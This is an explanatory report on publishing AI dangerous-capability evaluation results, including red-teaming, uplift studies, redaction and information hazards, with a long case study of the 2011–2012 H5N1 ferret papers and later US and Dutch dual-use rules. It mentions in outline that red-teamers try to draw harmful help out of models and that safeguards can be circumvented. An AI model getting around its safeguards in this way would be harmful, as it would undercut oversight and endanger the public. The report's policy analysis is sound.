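# Should the results of dangerous capability tests on AI models be made public?

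## What dangerous capability tests produce, and the ways to publish or withhold it

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause large-scale harm. AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI run these tests on their new models, and so do government institutes and independent evaluators. Most tests measure a model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or automate AI research. The results help developers decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to apply.

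Developers publish some of what these tests produce. They usually release a new model with a model report, also called a system card, which describes the tests and the safeguards. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue for an overall estimate of how much catastrophic risk their models pose. People disagree about how much detail these documents should include, much as biologists did about the H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012. Details that let an outsider check a developer's claim may also help someone who wants to misuse the model.

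### The forms of test

The simplest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and its July 2026 release has 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Anthropic gave a version of the test to its model Claude Mythos 5.1 and reported a score of 0.58 in the September 2026 system card, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The company treats any score at or above the experts' average as notable.

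The model beats virologists by a wide margin on virology questions, but that doesn't show whether it could help someone make a weapon. Other kinds of test try to measure that more directly. An agent task gives the model a long job to carry out. Two such tasks required it to design a whole process for acquiring a pathogen, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, just above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model, changing their approach as they go. Anthropic's red-teamers rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. An average would have hidden the disagreement among the chemists, two of whom found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert while a third gave it 0.

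An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI model and without it. These studies aim to measure harmful capability uplift, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public study of this kind in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 beginners had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading AI models of the day without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing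 cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%). A pooled estimate found that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Models of that generation already outscored experts on biology benchmarks, so a reader who had seen only those scores would have expected a much larger effect. The study is a poor guide to the far stronger models of late 2026, but it gives readers good reason to distrust any single published number.

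### What a test yields, and who could use it

A dangerous capability test produces much more than a score. The table draws on *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and on the reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

| What the test yields | Value as public evidence | Value to a misuser |
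|---|---|---|
| The question it asks | Shows which danger the testers looked for | Slight, unless a full attack scenario comes with it |
| Method | Lets other researchers judge or repeat the test | Slight in outline, sometimes more in full detail |
| Example tasks | Show how hard the test is and how close to real misuse | High if a task names a pathogen or technique |
| Score | Allows comparison between models and over time | Could point to the most useful model |
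| Human baseline | Gives the score a meaning | Almost none |
| How hard the testers pushed the model | Helps to tell a weak model from a weak test | High if it includes the prompts and tools |
| Transcripts of the model's answers | Let outsiders check the grading | High, since an answer may amount to instructions |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Show how far to trust the safeguards | High until the developer repairs them |
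| Judgement against a capability threshold | Opens the developer's conclusion to challenge | Almost none |

Experts disagree about which details to publish. The Forum's brief recommended sharing the detailed methods of uplift studies only with trusted experts or keeping them fully private. Eleven months later, Hong and colleagues published the detailed methods of their own uplift study, including the standard for success at each task.

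The row on how hard the testers pushed is the most awkward, because the detail matters to both kinds of reader. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can prove that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one. Their example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common class of software flaw. Other researchers then built better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone reading a reassuringly low score therefore needs to know how much effort went into raising it. But that scaffolding is also what an attacker would most like to have. The Forum found no consensus on publishing such methods, and suggested that developers might instead disclose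 the hours they spent.

Developers can test a model without its safeguards (pre-mitigation) or with them (post-mitigation). Many biology tests are done before safeguards are added, according to the Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy, and Anthropic ran several of its tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 with the training to refuse harmful requests removed. McCaslin and colleagues warn that reporting only post-mitigation results makes a model look less dangerous than it will be once someone gets around the safeguards. Developers should therefore publish both sets of results, but withhold the specific method of getting around the safeguards at least until they have blocked it.

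Publishing example tasks can also make a test less reliable, because published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), therefore proposes that evaluators hold back part of every question set. This would be sensible even if every question were harmless.

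The final judgement, whether a model has reached a capability threshold, is the safest result to publish and often the vaguest. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Its higher threshold, CB-2, covers models that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop novel weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it concedes that nobody can be fully confident either way, and concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. When the company reached the same verdict on the next version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that readers could not tell what higher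 number would have changed the answer. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state such numbers, which seem unlikely to help an attacker, and to say whether they chose them before running the test.

### Information hazards

The terms in the right-hand column of the table come from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard arises when just knowing that something is possible can set a capable person to work on it, even without specifics. An attention hazard arises when publicity points would-be attackers to an idea they might have overlooked, even though it was already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm and an attacker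 has to search for a good one, so defenders who discuss their worst vulnerabilities in public shorten the search.

Transcripts of a model explaining a laboratory procedure are a data hazard. News that a model can perform a step specialists thought was beyond it could be an idea hazard, and a striking score published with the model's name could be an attention hazard. Redacting details addresses only the danger from the transcripts. If the main finding is itself dangerous, a developer can remove the danger only by withholding that finding, which is the information the public most needs.

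Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them will infer that the information is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A blacked-out passage in a published report is conspicuous, and the sentences around it may reveal what sort of thing is missing.

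Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms but expressly leaves aside how common or serious they are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. Calling a finding an information hazard means that publishing it carries some risk, but doesn't settle whether to publish it.

### Between full publication and silence

A developer that does not want to publish everything has several options short of publishing nothing, and can combine them.

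One option is to delay publication. The Forum's brief suggests that information about a model's flaw might be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as twelve months. This works well for dangers that expire, but a method for making a pathogen remains dangerous after the developer patches its model.

A published summary gives the conclusion without the details, which protects much of the sensitive information but means readers have to take the rest on trust. Another option is redaction, which removes part of a document before publication. McCaslin and colleagues show that a redacted test question can still tell readers how demanding the test is without revealing how to pass it. In their invented example, markers replace the pathogen, the trait under study and the genetic change, and a note gives the approximate length of the missing laboratory steps.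 Another line places the question at the 54th percentile of the test for difficulty.

Tiered access gives different readers different amounts of detail, so someone has to decide whom to trust. The Canadian guidance starts from a presumption of maximum transparency, then divides readers into the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers who need to know about a weakness to fix it. The Forum has its own tiers.

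Attestation is a statement by an outside party that it has seen withheld evidence, along with its conclusions from that evidence. McCaslin and colleagues let a model report omit sensitive details without losing marks, provided an independent body has received them and says so in the report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the independent evaluator METR drew on a copy of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public version. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had shaped its conclusions. With attestation, the public still has to trust someone, but that can be the outside party rather than the company selling the product.

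Not mentioning a test at all is the hardest of these choices to detect, because readers can't tell that the test was run. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for better reporting, therefore asks evaluators to disclose whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and which audiences received results at each stage. Google DeepMind publishes model reports, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the company's safety framework, found no commitment in it to publish evaluation reports for the models the company deploys. The framework offered to share information with governments in serious cases, subject to confidentiality and proprietary concerns.

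### Two claims and a third motive

The argument for publishing is that outsiders cannot hold a developer accountable for risks they don't know about. McCaslin and colleagues support it with cases from other industries. The drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. They show that companies have hidden what they knew to protect their products, but not that any AI developer has.

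In 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about the company's own account of incidents involving its models. The earliest had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its evaluation transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look. Casar could question this timeline only because Anthropic had given him the dates.

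The argument for withholding is that some findings do harm if they become known. There is less evidence for this. The Forum's brief describes what might happen but cites no case of an attacker learning anything from an evaluation report. The lack of cases is only weakly reassuring, because an attacker who had learned something would be unlikely to reveal it. The possible harms are also large enough that even a small chance of contributing to one deserves weight.

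Commercial secrecy is a different motive, though it often accompanies the second claim. Bostrom lists it separately as intellectual property hazard, the risk that a rival firm obtains a company's valuable knowledge. This harms the company rather than the victims of an attack. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026), a summary of a major international review, notes that developers often keep key information proprietary. The same information can be sensitive for both security and business reasons. For example, scaffolding that makes a model better at finding software flaws is useful to both criminals and competitors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) observes that disclosing training data helps evaluators infer what dangerous abilities a model may have learned, but increases both security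 and intellectual property risks.

Commercial sensitivity and hazard justify different amounts of secrecy. Protecting a trade secret justifies withholding information from rivals, but not from a regulator or auditor who has promised confidentiality, whereas a serious enough hazard may justify withholding it from nearly everyone. Readers can't tell which motive lies behind a redaction unless the developer says. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave both reasons for its redactions, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Anthropic judged the public benefit itself, but it also showed METR all the redacted text and asked for comments on whether the redactions were appropriate, so at least one outside reader could tell a hazard from a trade secret.

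## The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

In December 2011 the US government asked two scientific journals to leave the methods out of two papers on bird flu. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on biology that could be misused, had recommended this, and its members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. By the end of March 2012 the board had voted in favor of publishing both papers. Its members explained each decision in print and its chair answered questions in the Senate, so the case gives an unusually clear view of how experts decided to withhold a dangerous finding and why they changed their minds.

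### Two studies in ferrets

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that spreads easily among birds. It seldom infects people, but it has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the World Health Organization's count as 604 confirmed cases and 357 deaths by May 2012. Nearly all of these people had been in close contact with infected poultry. Before 2011, scientists did not know whether the virus could evolve to spread easily from person to person. The answer mattered to governments, which were deciding how much to spend on preparing for an H5N1 pandemic without knowing whether one was possible.

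The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two groups to find out whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Ron Fouchier led the other at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. Both groups used ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research, and both produced a virus that spread through the air between animals in separate cages. Kawaoka sent his paper to the journal *Nature*, and Fouchier sent his to *Science*.

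Fouchier's virus was more alarming than Kawaoka's. Kawaoka's was a hybrid of H5N1 and the much milder virus behind the 2009 pandemic. It killed none of the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's was a modified form of H5N1, and people argued for months about how deadly it was. Fouchier said it spread less well than seasonal flu and caused a milder illness. But it did kill ferrets given a high dose directly into the airway, as CIDRAP News reported in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012).

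### Conclusions without methods

*Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, the 2013 edition of the same Congressional Research Service briefing, says that NIH did not know the results could be misused until the researchers submitted their manuscripts. In October 2011 the government sent the papers to the NSABB, which had nearly 25 members, mostly biologists and public health experts, with a few lawyers. In 2005 the board had reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic virus and advised open publication.

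Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, later told a Senate hearing that this time the board had agreed unanimously not to publish the papers in full, and had then chosen redaction by a split vote (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Biological Security*, 2012). Since no member wanted full publication, those who voted against redaction presumably wanted to publish nothing.

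The board's members explained their reasons in a January 2012 article, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They asked whether someone could use the papers to build a virus that would kill more people than the 1918 pandemic did. They conceded that the risk was hard to assess because it depended on the intentions and skills of unknown people, but they judged the possible harm so large that it outweighed the benefits of publishing the details. Kenneth Berns, one of the members, added that nobody could be sure the available vaccines and drugs would work or that there would be enough of them. He found the risk of misuse more frightening than in any other case the board had considered, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

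Besides terrorism, the board feared that detailed papers would encourage more laboratories to work with the viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely, as Butler and Ledford report in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Redaction could also reduce this risk by making the work harder to repeat.

The board wanted the main result made public. Its members reasoned that such a virus might arise naturally, and that governments could prepare only if they knew this was possible. The board therefore advised the journals to publish the conclusions "without experimental details and mutation data that would enable replication", as quoted in Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*. In Bostrom's terms, it was willing to accept an idea hazard to avoid a data hazard. It also asked the authors to explain the purpose of the research and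 the precautions they had taken.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, accepted the advice and sent it to the authors and journals on December 20. HHS could only ask, because it had no authority over publishers, and an earlier attempt to discourage a journal from publishing a worrying paper had failed. *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to cut the papers. Their one condition, which Butler describes in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, was that the government create a way for researchers and health officials who needed the full papers to get them.

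No such system existed. A researcher named Steinbruner told Scientific American that he and his colleagues had studied a scenario much like this one about five years earlier and realised that the government would need to build such a system.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers agreed to pause this line of work for 60 days so that governments could discuss it. They later extended the pause, which lasted a year.

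### The meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) called 22 people to a meeting in Geneva on February 16 and 17. They read the full and redacted versions of the papers under tight security. The WHO asked them only for practical answers on access to the findings and storage of the viruses, and left the wider debate about such research for later meetings.

The group preferred full publication "from a public health perspective". It thought the genetic data would help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and might help with vaccines. It also doubted that redaction would hide much, because neither team had used new methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

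That last argument is weaker than it looks, because redaction might still slow down people who are not experts. The Congressional Research Service describes the danger that someone without the skill to do the original research might manage to repeat it from a published account. The argument does show that redaction would have offered little protection against a well-equipped state laboratory, whose experts could fill in the gaps.

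The group agreed that redaction was not workable for these two papers, but it recommended delaying publication for a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of whether the laboratories were safe enough. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told Butler that trying to educate the public out of its worries was a thoroughly discredited strategy.

Most of the 22 people at the meeting were flu researchers. CIDRAP News noted in *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) that the group included Fouchier, Kawaoka and officials from the institute that had funded their work. Fouchier and Kawaoka were therefore helping to decide whether their own papers should be published, and a preference for publication from such a group is weak evidence about the risks. That doesn't make the group's reasoning wrong, and nobody else knew the science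 as well. Keim also attended, and he and the US officials still opposed full publication when the meeting ended. HHS said afterwards that it stood by its December advice but would consider what the meeting had discussed. NIH then asked Fouchier and Kawaoka for revised manuscripts that included the new information, so that the board could review them again.

### Why restricted access failed

The December advice depended on a second channel for getting the full papers to the right people. The government tried all winter to set one up but failed.

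Some of the obstacles were organisational. Someone had to decide who had a legitimate need for the details, both at the time and years later, when new researchers entered the field. Someone also had to hold the files and send them securely to laboratories and health ministries worldwide. The system would need a penalty for passing the details on and a rule for publishing work that built on them. The participants in Geneva raised many of these questions but could not answer any of them in the time available.

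Export law created a further problem that few people seem to have foreseen. The United States restricts the export of equipment and information that could be used for weapons. Basic research is normally exempt. But according to GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), Alice Gast, a university president who had recently co-chaired an expert panel on these laws, explained that the exemption holds only while researchers share their results openly. Once both teams had reluctantly agreed to limit who could read their papers, the exemption no longer applied. From then on, a scientist could need a licence to discuss the details with a colleague overseas, or even with a foreign colleague working in an American laboratory.

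So restricting the papers created legal barriers for the people who were supposed to receive them. When the board met again in March, foreign experts could read the manuscripts only because the US and Dutch governments had issued special licences, and they had to return their paper copies afterwards. The Dutch government later used its export rules against Fouchier's paper.

Withholding the results also posed a diplomatic problem. Flu research depends on countries with outbreaks sending virus samples to laboratories elsewhere. In 2011, after years of hard negotiation, the WHO's member states had agreed that countries that share samples should also share in the benefits of the research. If the United States withheld results from the countries where H5N1 was killing people, some of them might stop sending samples.

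It was also unclear how much of the work was still secret. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert at Rutgers University who thought that NIH should never have funded the studies, pointed out that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. Scientists also discuss unfinished work at conferences and seminars, long before anyone considers restricting it.

The board's own documents describe controlled access as an unsolved problem rather than an impossible one. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the account of its March meeting, acknowledges complex questions about controlled access, "many of them legal issues", but calls a workable system essential. According to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), published that November, officials told the board in March that they had not yet found a mechanism but were still looking. But Michael Imperiale,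 a microbiologist on the board, told GBH that the members had heard it "wouldn't be possible" to share the papers with only some people. Either way, the board had no system it could use for these two papers.

The Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal money might overcome the obstacles. The government already keeps restricted documents and vets the scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. Building on those systems would have taken time, but the government had given itself about three months, and two finished papers were waiting at the journals. The failure is good evidence that nobody can improvise restricted access across borders in the middle of a dispute, but much weaker evidence against a system built in advance.

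### The second vote

The board met in private on March 29 and 30. Its members read the revised manuscripts and questioned the authors, Fouchier for more than two hours. They also heard from flu experts, health officials and journal editors, and received a classified briefing from the intelligence agencies. They then voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

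The board favoured openness by default. It would support withholding information only if someone could directly misuse it to cause significant harm in the near term, or if the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. The majority concluded that neither paper met either condition. In their view, the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the papers would not immediately help an attacker. They also expected the data to help with surveillance and with decisions about which vaccines to stockpile. They worried that other countries would think the United States was hiding information about a disease that threatened them. They were satisfied that both teams had worked under rigorous safety conditions.

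The six dissenters disagreed about the central fact, believing that Fouchier's virus did spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain it came from. They considered the paper "immediately and directly enabling" for someone who wanted to cause harm, and thought its benefits were uncertain and some way off. Wild viruses might not evolve as Fouchier's had in the laboratory, and health workers who concentrated on his list of mutations might miss more important ones. In any case, existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

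The dissenters accepted Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains. Keim gave the Senate committee a similar explanation for the different votes. He said that biologists prefer to do risky experiments with a weakened organism, and that the board thought Kawaoka's approach controlled the danger better. Both laboratories had exceeded the required safety standards, so the different votes did not reflect carelessness by either team.

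Even the majority did not want everything published. The board asked Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), this sounded like a reference to a newer result Fouchier had described to the members but not put in his manuscript. The board thus still held that some findings are too dangerous to publish, though it had decided that the manuscript itself could be published.

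The government accepted the board's new advice in April. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) wrote that he and the HHS Secretary agreed with the board. He repeated its two main reasons: the information would help surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2. *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22, after the Dutch government had allowed its release.

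### What changed between the votes

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the board listed the reasons for its reversal without ranking them. At about the same time, the members received new manuscripts, new evidence from flu experts and new security advice, and lost one of their options. Outsiders cannot completely separate the effects of these changes, but the members' own accounts make some explanations more convincing than others.

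The official explanation for the board's new advice was that the manuscripts had been revised. Amy Patterson, the NIH official who managed the board, insisted that the government had asked it only to judge the new versions, not to reconsider its old advice. The most important clarification was that Fouchier's virus killed ferrets only when the researchers put it directly into their airways. Many people had wrongly believed that it also killed ferrets that caught it through the air.

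This clarification corrected a real exaggeration, but it did not show that the virus was mild. Natural H5N1 behaves the same way in ferrets, and it kills people. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh and opposed publication, made this point to the Senate committee and said he had seen no public evidence that the altered virus would be less dangerous to humans. Keim admitted that the experiments had used few ferrets and that some of the data were less than definitive. The six dissenters saw the same clarification and still thought the virus highly dangerous. The clarification could have persuaded some members, but on its own it was a weak reason to reverse the decision, especially as the revised papers still contained the methods that the board had wanted to remove.

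The flu experts' evidence was mainly about benefits. Kawaoka believed that it had been decisive, because he and Fouchier had explained how close the viruses already circulating were to becoming transmissible. Each of the changes that Fouchier's team identified had turned up separately in wild viruses, which gave health officials a reason to look for them. The board also saw data on how H5N1 was evolving in the field. Collins called these data "highly pertinent", but they were unpublished, so the public could not examine them at the time.

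Inglesby doubted that surveillance would gain much in the short term. He said that few laboratories were sequencing bird flu samples quickly enough, and that if they did find a worrying mutation in a flock, the response would be to kill the birds, as happens anyway. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that had funded the studies, replied that science advances in small steps and that research need not have an immediate use to be worth publishing. This is a fair defence of basic research, but the majority had been persuaded by a different argument, that the data would be directly useful for surveillance. Inglesby agreed with Fauci about research in general but said that this rare case called for a higher standard.

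The classified briefing seems to have mattered more. Keim told the senators that it had "a great effect" on the members' decisions. It left many of them with the impression that full publication would add little to the risk of misuse, and that withholding the papers would probably damage fragile international agreements on flu. If the first judgement was right, the main reason for the December decision no longer held. But the members could not check it, because the supporting evidence, the briefers told them, was classified at a higher level. Keim said the board, made up mostly of academics, had to take the assessment largely on faith. He thought any advisory board might sometimes have to do the same.

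Redaction had also become impossible. GBH's report, drawing on Imperiale's account, called the lack of a middle course "one big reason" for the board's change of mind. A member who in November preferred redaction, then full publication, then no publication would now vote to publish, even with the same opinion of the virus. The votes fit this explanation well. In 2011 the board had proposed the same treatment for both papers, although Kawaoka's hybrid was already the milder of the two viruses. When the board had to choose between full publication and none, it voted unanimously to publish the paper on the milder virus and divided over the other.

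However, the votes would look much the same if the new information had simply made both viruses seem less dangerous, which is closer to what the board said. Its statement on the day of the vote said that "the additional information changed the board's risk-benefit calculation". Keim also mentioned the government's new policy on risky research, released on the first day of the meeting, as part of the background to the decision. The members' accounts suggest that the secret briefing and the loss of the middle option changed more votes than the clarifications about ferrets did. But Keim testified that most of the members who voted to publish were still troubled by the research. The board's November report concluded that such decisions rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

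### Complaints about the process

Almost everyone agreed that the review had come too late. The researchers had finished the experiments and submitted the papers before any official asked whether the results were dangerous. By then the viruses existed, and the government could try to control only their description. The board had proposed in 2007 that institutions look for such problems early in a project, but the government had not put a working system in place. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner called the government's handling "ad hoc, delayed, and inadequate". The White House science adviser, John Holdren, replied that the circumstances were unprecedented, according to Akst's *White House Weighs in on H5N1*. The board's recommendation was unprecedented, but its 2007 proposal shows that the government had known for years that a case like this might arise.

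Keim told the Senate committee that he would do many things differently, starting with making sure someone reviewed such research long before it reached the board. Ebright was blunter, telling Butler and Ledford that "information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified."

The choice of witnesses was more contentious. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the six dissenters, wrote to Patterson on April 12 that officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. Maher reported on the leaked letter in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Osterholm complained that most of the invited experts did this kind of research themselves and so had an interest in the outcome. He said he had suggested several independent scientists, but none were invited. He also called the security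 briefing one of the most incomplete and "useless" he had ever attended. CIDRAP News reported in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* that another dissenter, the retired judge Susan Ehrlich, said the letter made "very valid points".

Patterson replied point by point in a letter, which CIDRAP News covered in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). (Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News, though the article gives Patterson's side at length.) She said that NIH had sent the members a draft agenda on March 21 and could find no comments from Osterholm, and that it had received no names from him. The two accounts contradict each other on this last point. She added that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented the people who track the virus, and that many members had found the security briefing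 thorough. She argued that the board's own members were the disinterested experts Osterholm wanted.

Keim, who had voted on the papers and had no need to defend NIH's planning, accepted part of the complaint. He told the senators that the witness list was biased because the main speakers were the two authors, who wanted to publish in prestigious journals, and a collaborator of theirs whose work depended on the mutation data. He didn't think this had distorted the result, since scientists spend their careers challenging one another's claims. That answer is reasonable for the ferret experiments but less convincing for the security briefing, where by his own account the members could not challenge the claims.

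Osterholm also charged that the board had "kicked the can down the road". He argued that if officials couldn't find a way to share this paper with a limited group, they would face the same difficulty with Fouchier's next result, which might be more dangerous. Patterson thought Osterholm was confusing a specific task, advising on two manuscripts, with a much larger problem that the government was working on separately. But Keim told the committee that one board member had made the same complaint in almost the same words. The board itself had also predicted in its findings that research unsuitable for wide release would appear "in the very near future".

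Finally, the board could only give advice. It answered the government's questions, and neither the government nor the journals had to follow its answers. The editors of *Nature* stressed that they had delayed Kawaoka's paper voluntarily. They commissioned their own assessment of its risks and benefits, which favoured full publication, and made their own decision. Both journals waited for the board each time, so its lack of formal power did not change the outcome in 2012. It might in another case, because a journal in another country could lawfully print what an American one had agreed to hold back, or a scientist could post the paper online. Keim saw an advantage in the board's position, because its members did not work for the government and most worked outside flu research, whereas the agencies that fund a study and the scientists who carry it out have a stake in its success.

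The editors of *Nature* announced that they would not again consider redacting key details from any paper or limiting access to selected readers, while the editors of *Science* supported an international system for giving sensitive findings to people with a need to know. In November 2012, eleven months after the government had promised to work on such a system, the board reported that it still did not exist. Without it, a researcher could publish a dangerous result openly, or the government could severely restrict the result, for example by classifying it.

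## Rules on dual-use research after H5N1

On March 29, 2012, the day the board began its second review of the H5N1 papers, the US government released a policy meant to identify such work before the experiments were finished. Officials then revised the rules repeatedly. At first they reviewed a short list of experiments, but by July 2026 they were refusing to fund a broad class of experiments.

### Review before the experiment

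*United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) covered dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is life-science research that could readily be misapplied to cause serious harm. A project needed a review if it involved one of 15 pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus, the plague bacterium or highly pathogenic bird flu, and was reasonably likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the pathogen spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist treatment. Fouchier's ferret study would have met both conditions from the start.

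The agencies that funded the research had to review new proposals and the progress reports of existing projects, weigh the risks against the benefits, and agree on a plan with the researcher or institution to reduce the risks. A plan could change the experiment, add security, and settle how and when the researchers would communicate their results, and possibly how widely. If no plan reduced the risk enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or withdraw the funding.

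The policy thus kept redaction as a last resort without solving its earlier problems. According to a footnote, restricting a publication might make export-control law apply, as it had that winter. The policy also provided no way to give an unredacted paper to the people who needed it.

In September 2014 a second policy gave part of the oversight work to universities and other research institutions. Those that did federally funded research on the 15 agents had to set up review committees, and their plans had to cover the communication of results as well as the laboratory work. HHS explained that institutions know their own research best and are best placed to promote responsible conduct. Institutions also want the grants, so the policy gave an early say to people with a stake in the outcome of the review.

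Accidents had by then changed the debate. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (Koos van der Bruggen, 2015) lists three from the summer of 2014: federal laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten samples of smallpox and sent out a dangerous strain of flu. People who had worried mainly about terrorists reading a paper now worried more about a virus escaping. In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The DURC policies had not covered such work on the SARS and MERS viruses, because neither was among the 15 agents.

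The pause also affected research outside the United States. In 2015 a Dutch radio station reported that some flu research in the Netherlands had stopped because it depended on American money. Answering questions from the Dutch lower house, the health minister, Edith Schippers, said that projects funded largely by the United States could continue if they met the American conditions (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn*, 2015). Funding research abroad let the American government set terms for it, whereas in 2011 it could only ask two journals to cut material from their papers.

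### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had no early review process for such research, and the American debate over Fouchier's project took it by surprise. According to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, many officials wanted to block publication outright but lacked the legal means. They did have a European Union regulation that required a licence to send certain dual-use technology outside the EU, and its list included highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses.

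In April 2012 the Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, would be an export and would need a permit. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, describes this as the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a paper to an international journal. Submitting it without a permit carried a maximum penalty of six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Henk Bleker, the member of the government responsible, told the lower house of parliament that the permit requirement was not a ban on publication.

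Fouchier first said he did not need a licence, then applied under protest. The government consulted scientists and security experts at a closed meeting in The Hague and granted the licence on April 27. Its statement mentioned academic freedom, health, safety and the American board's advice, but as Enemark observes, it is unclear how officials weighed them.

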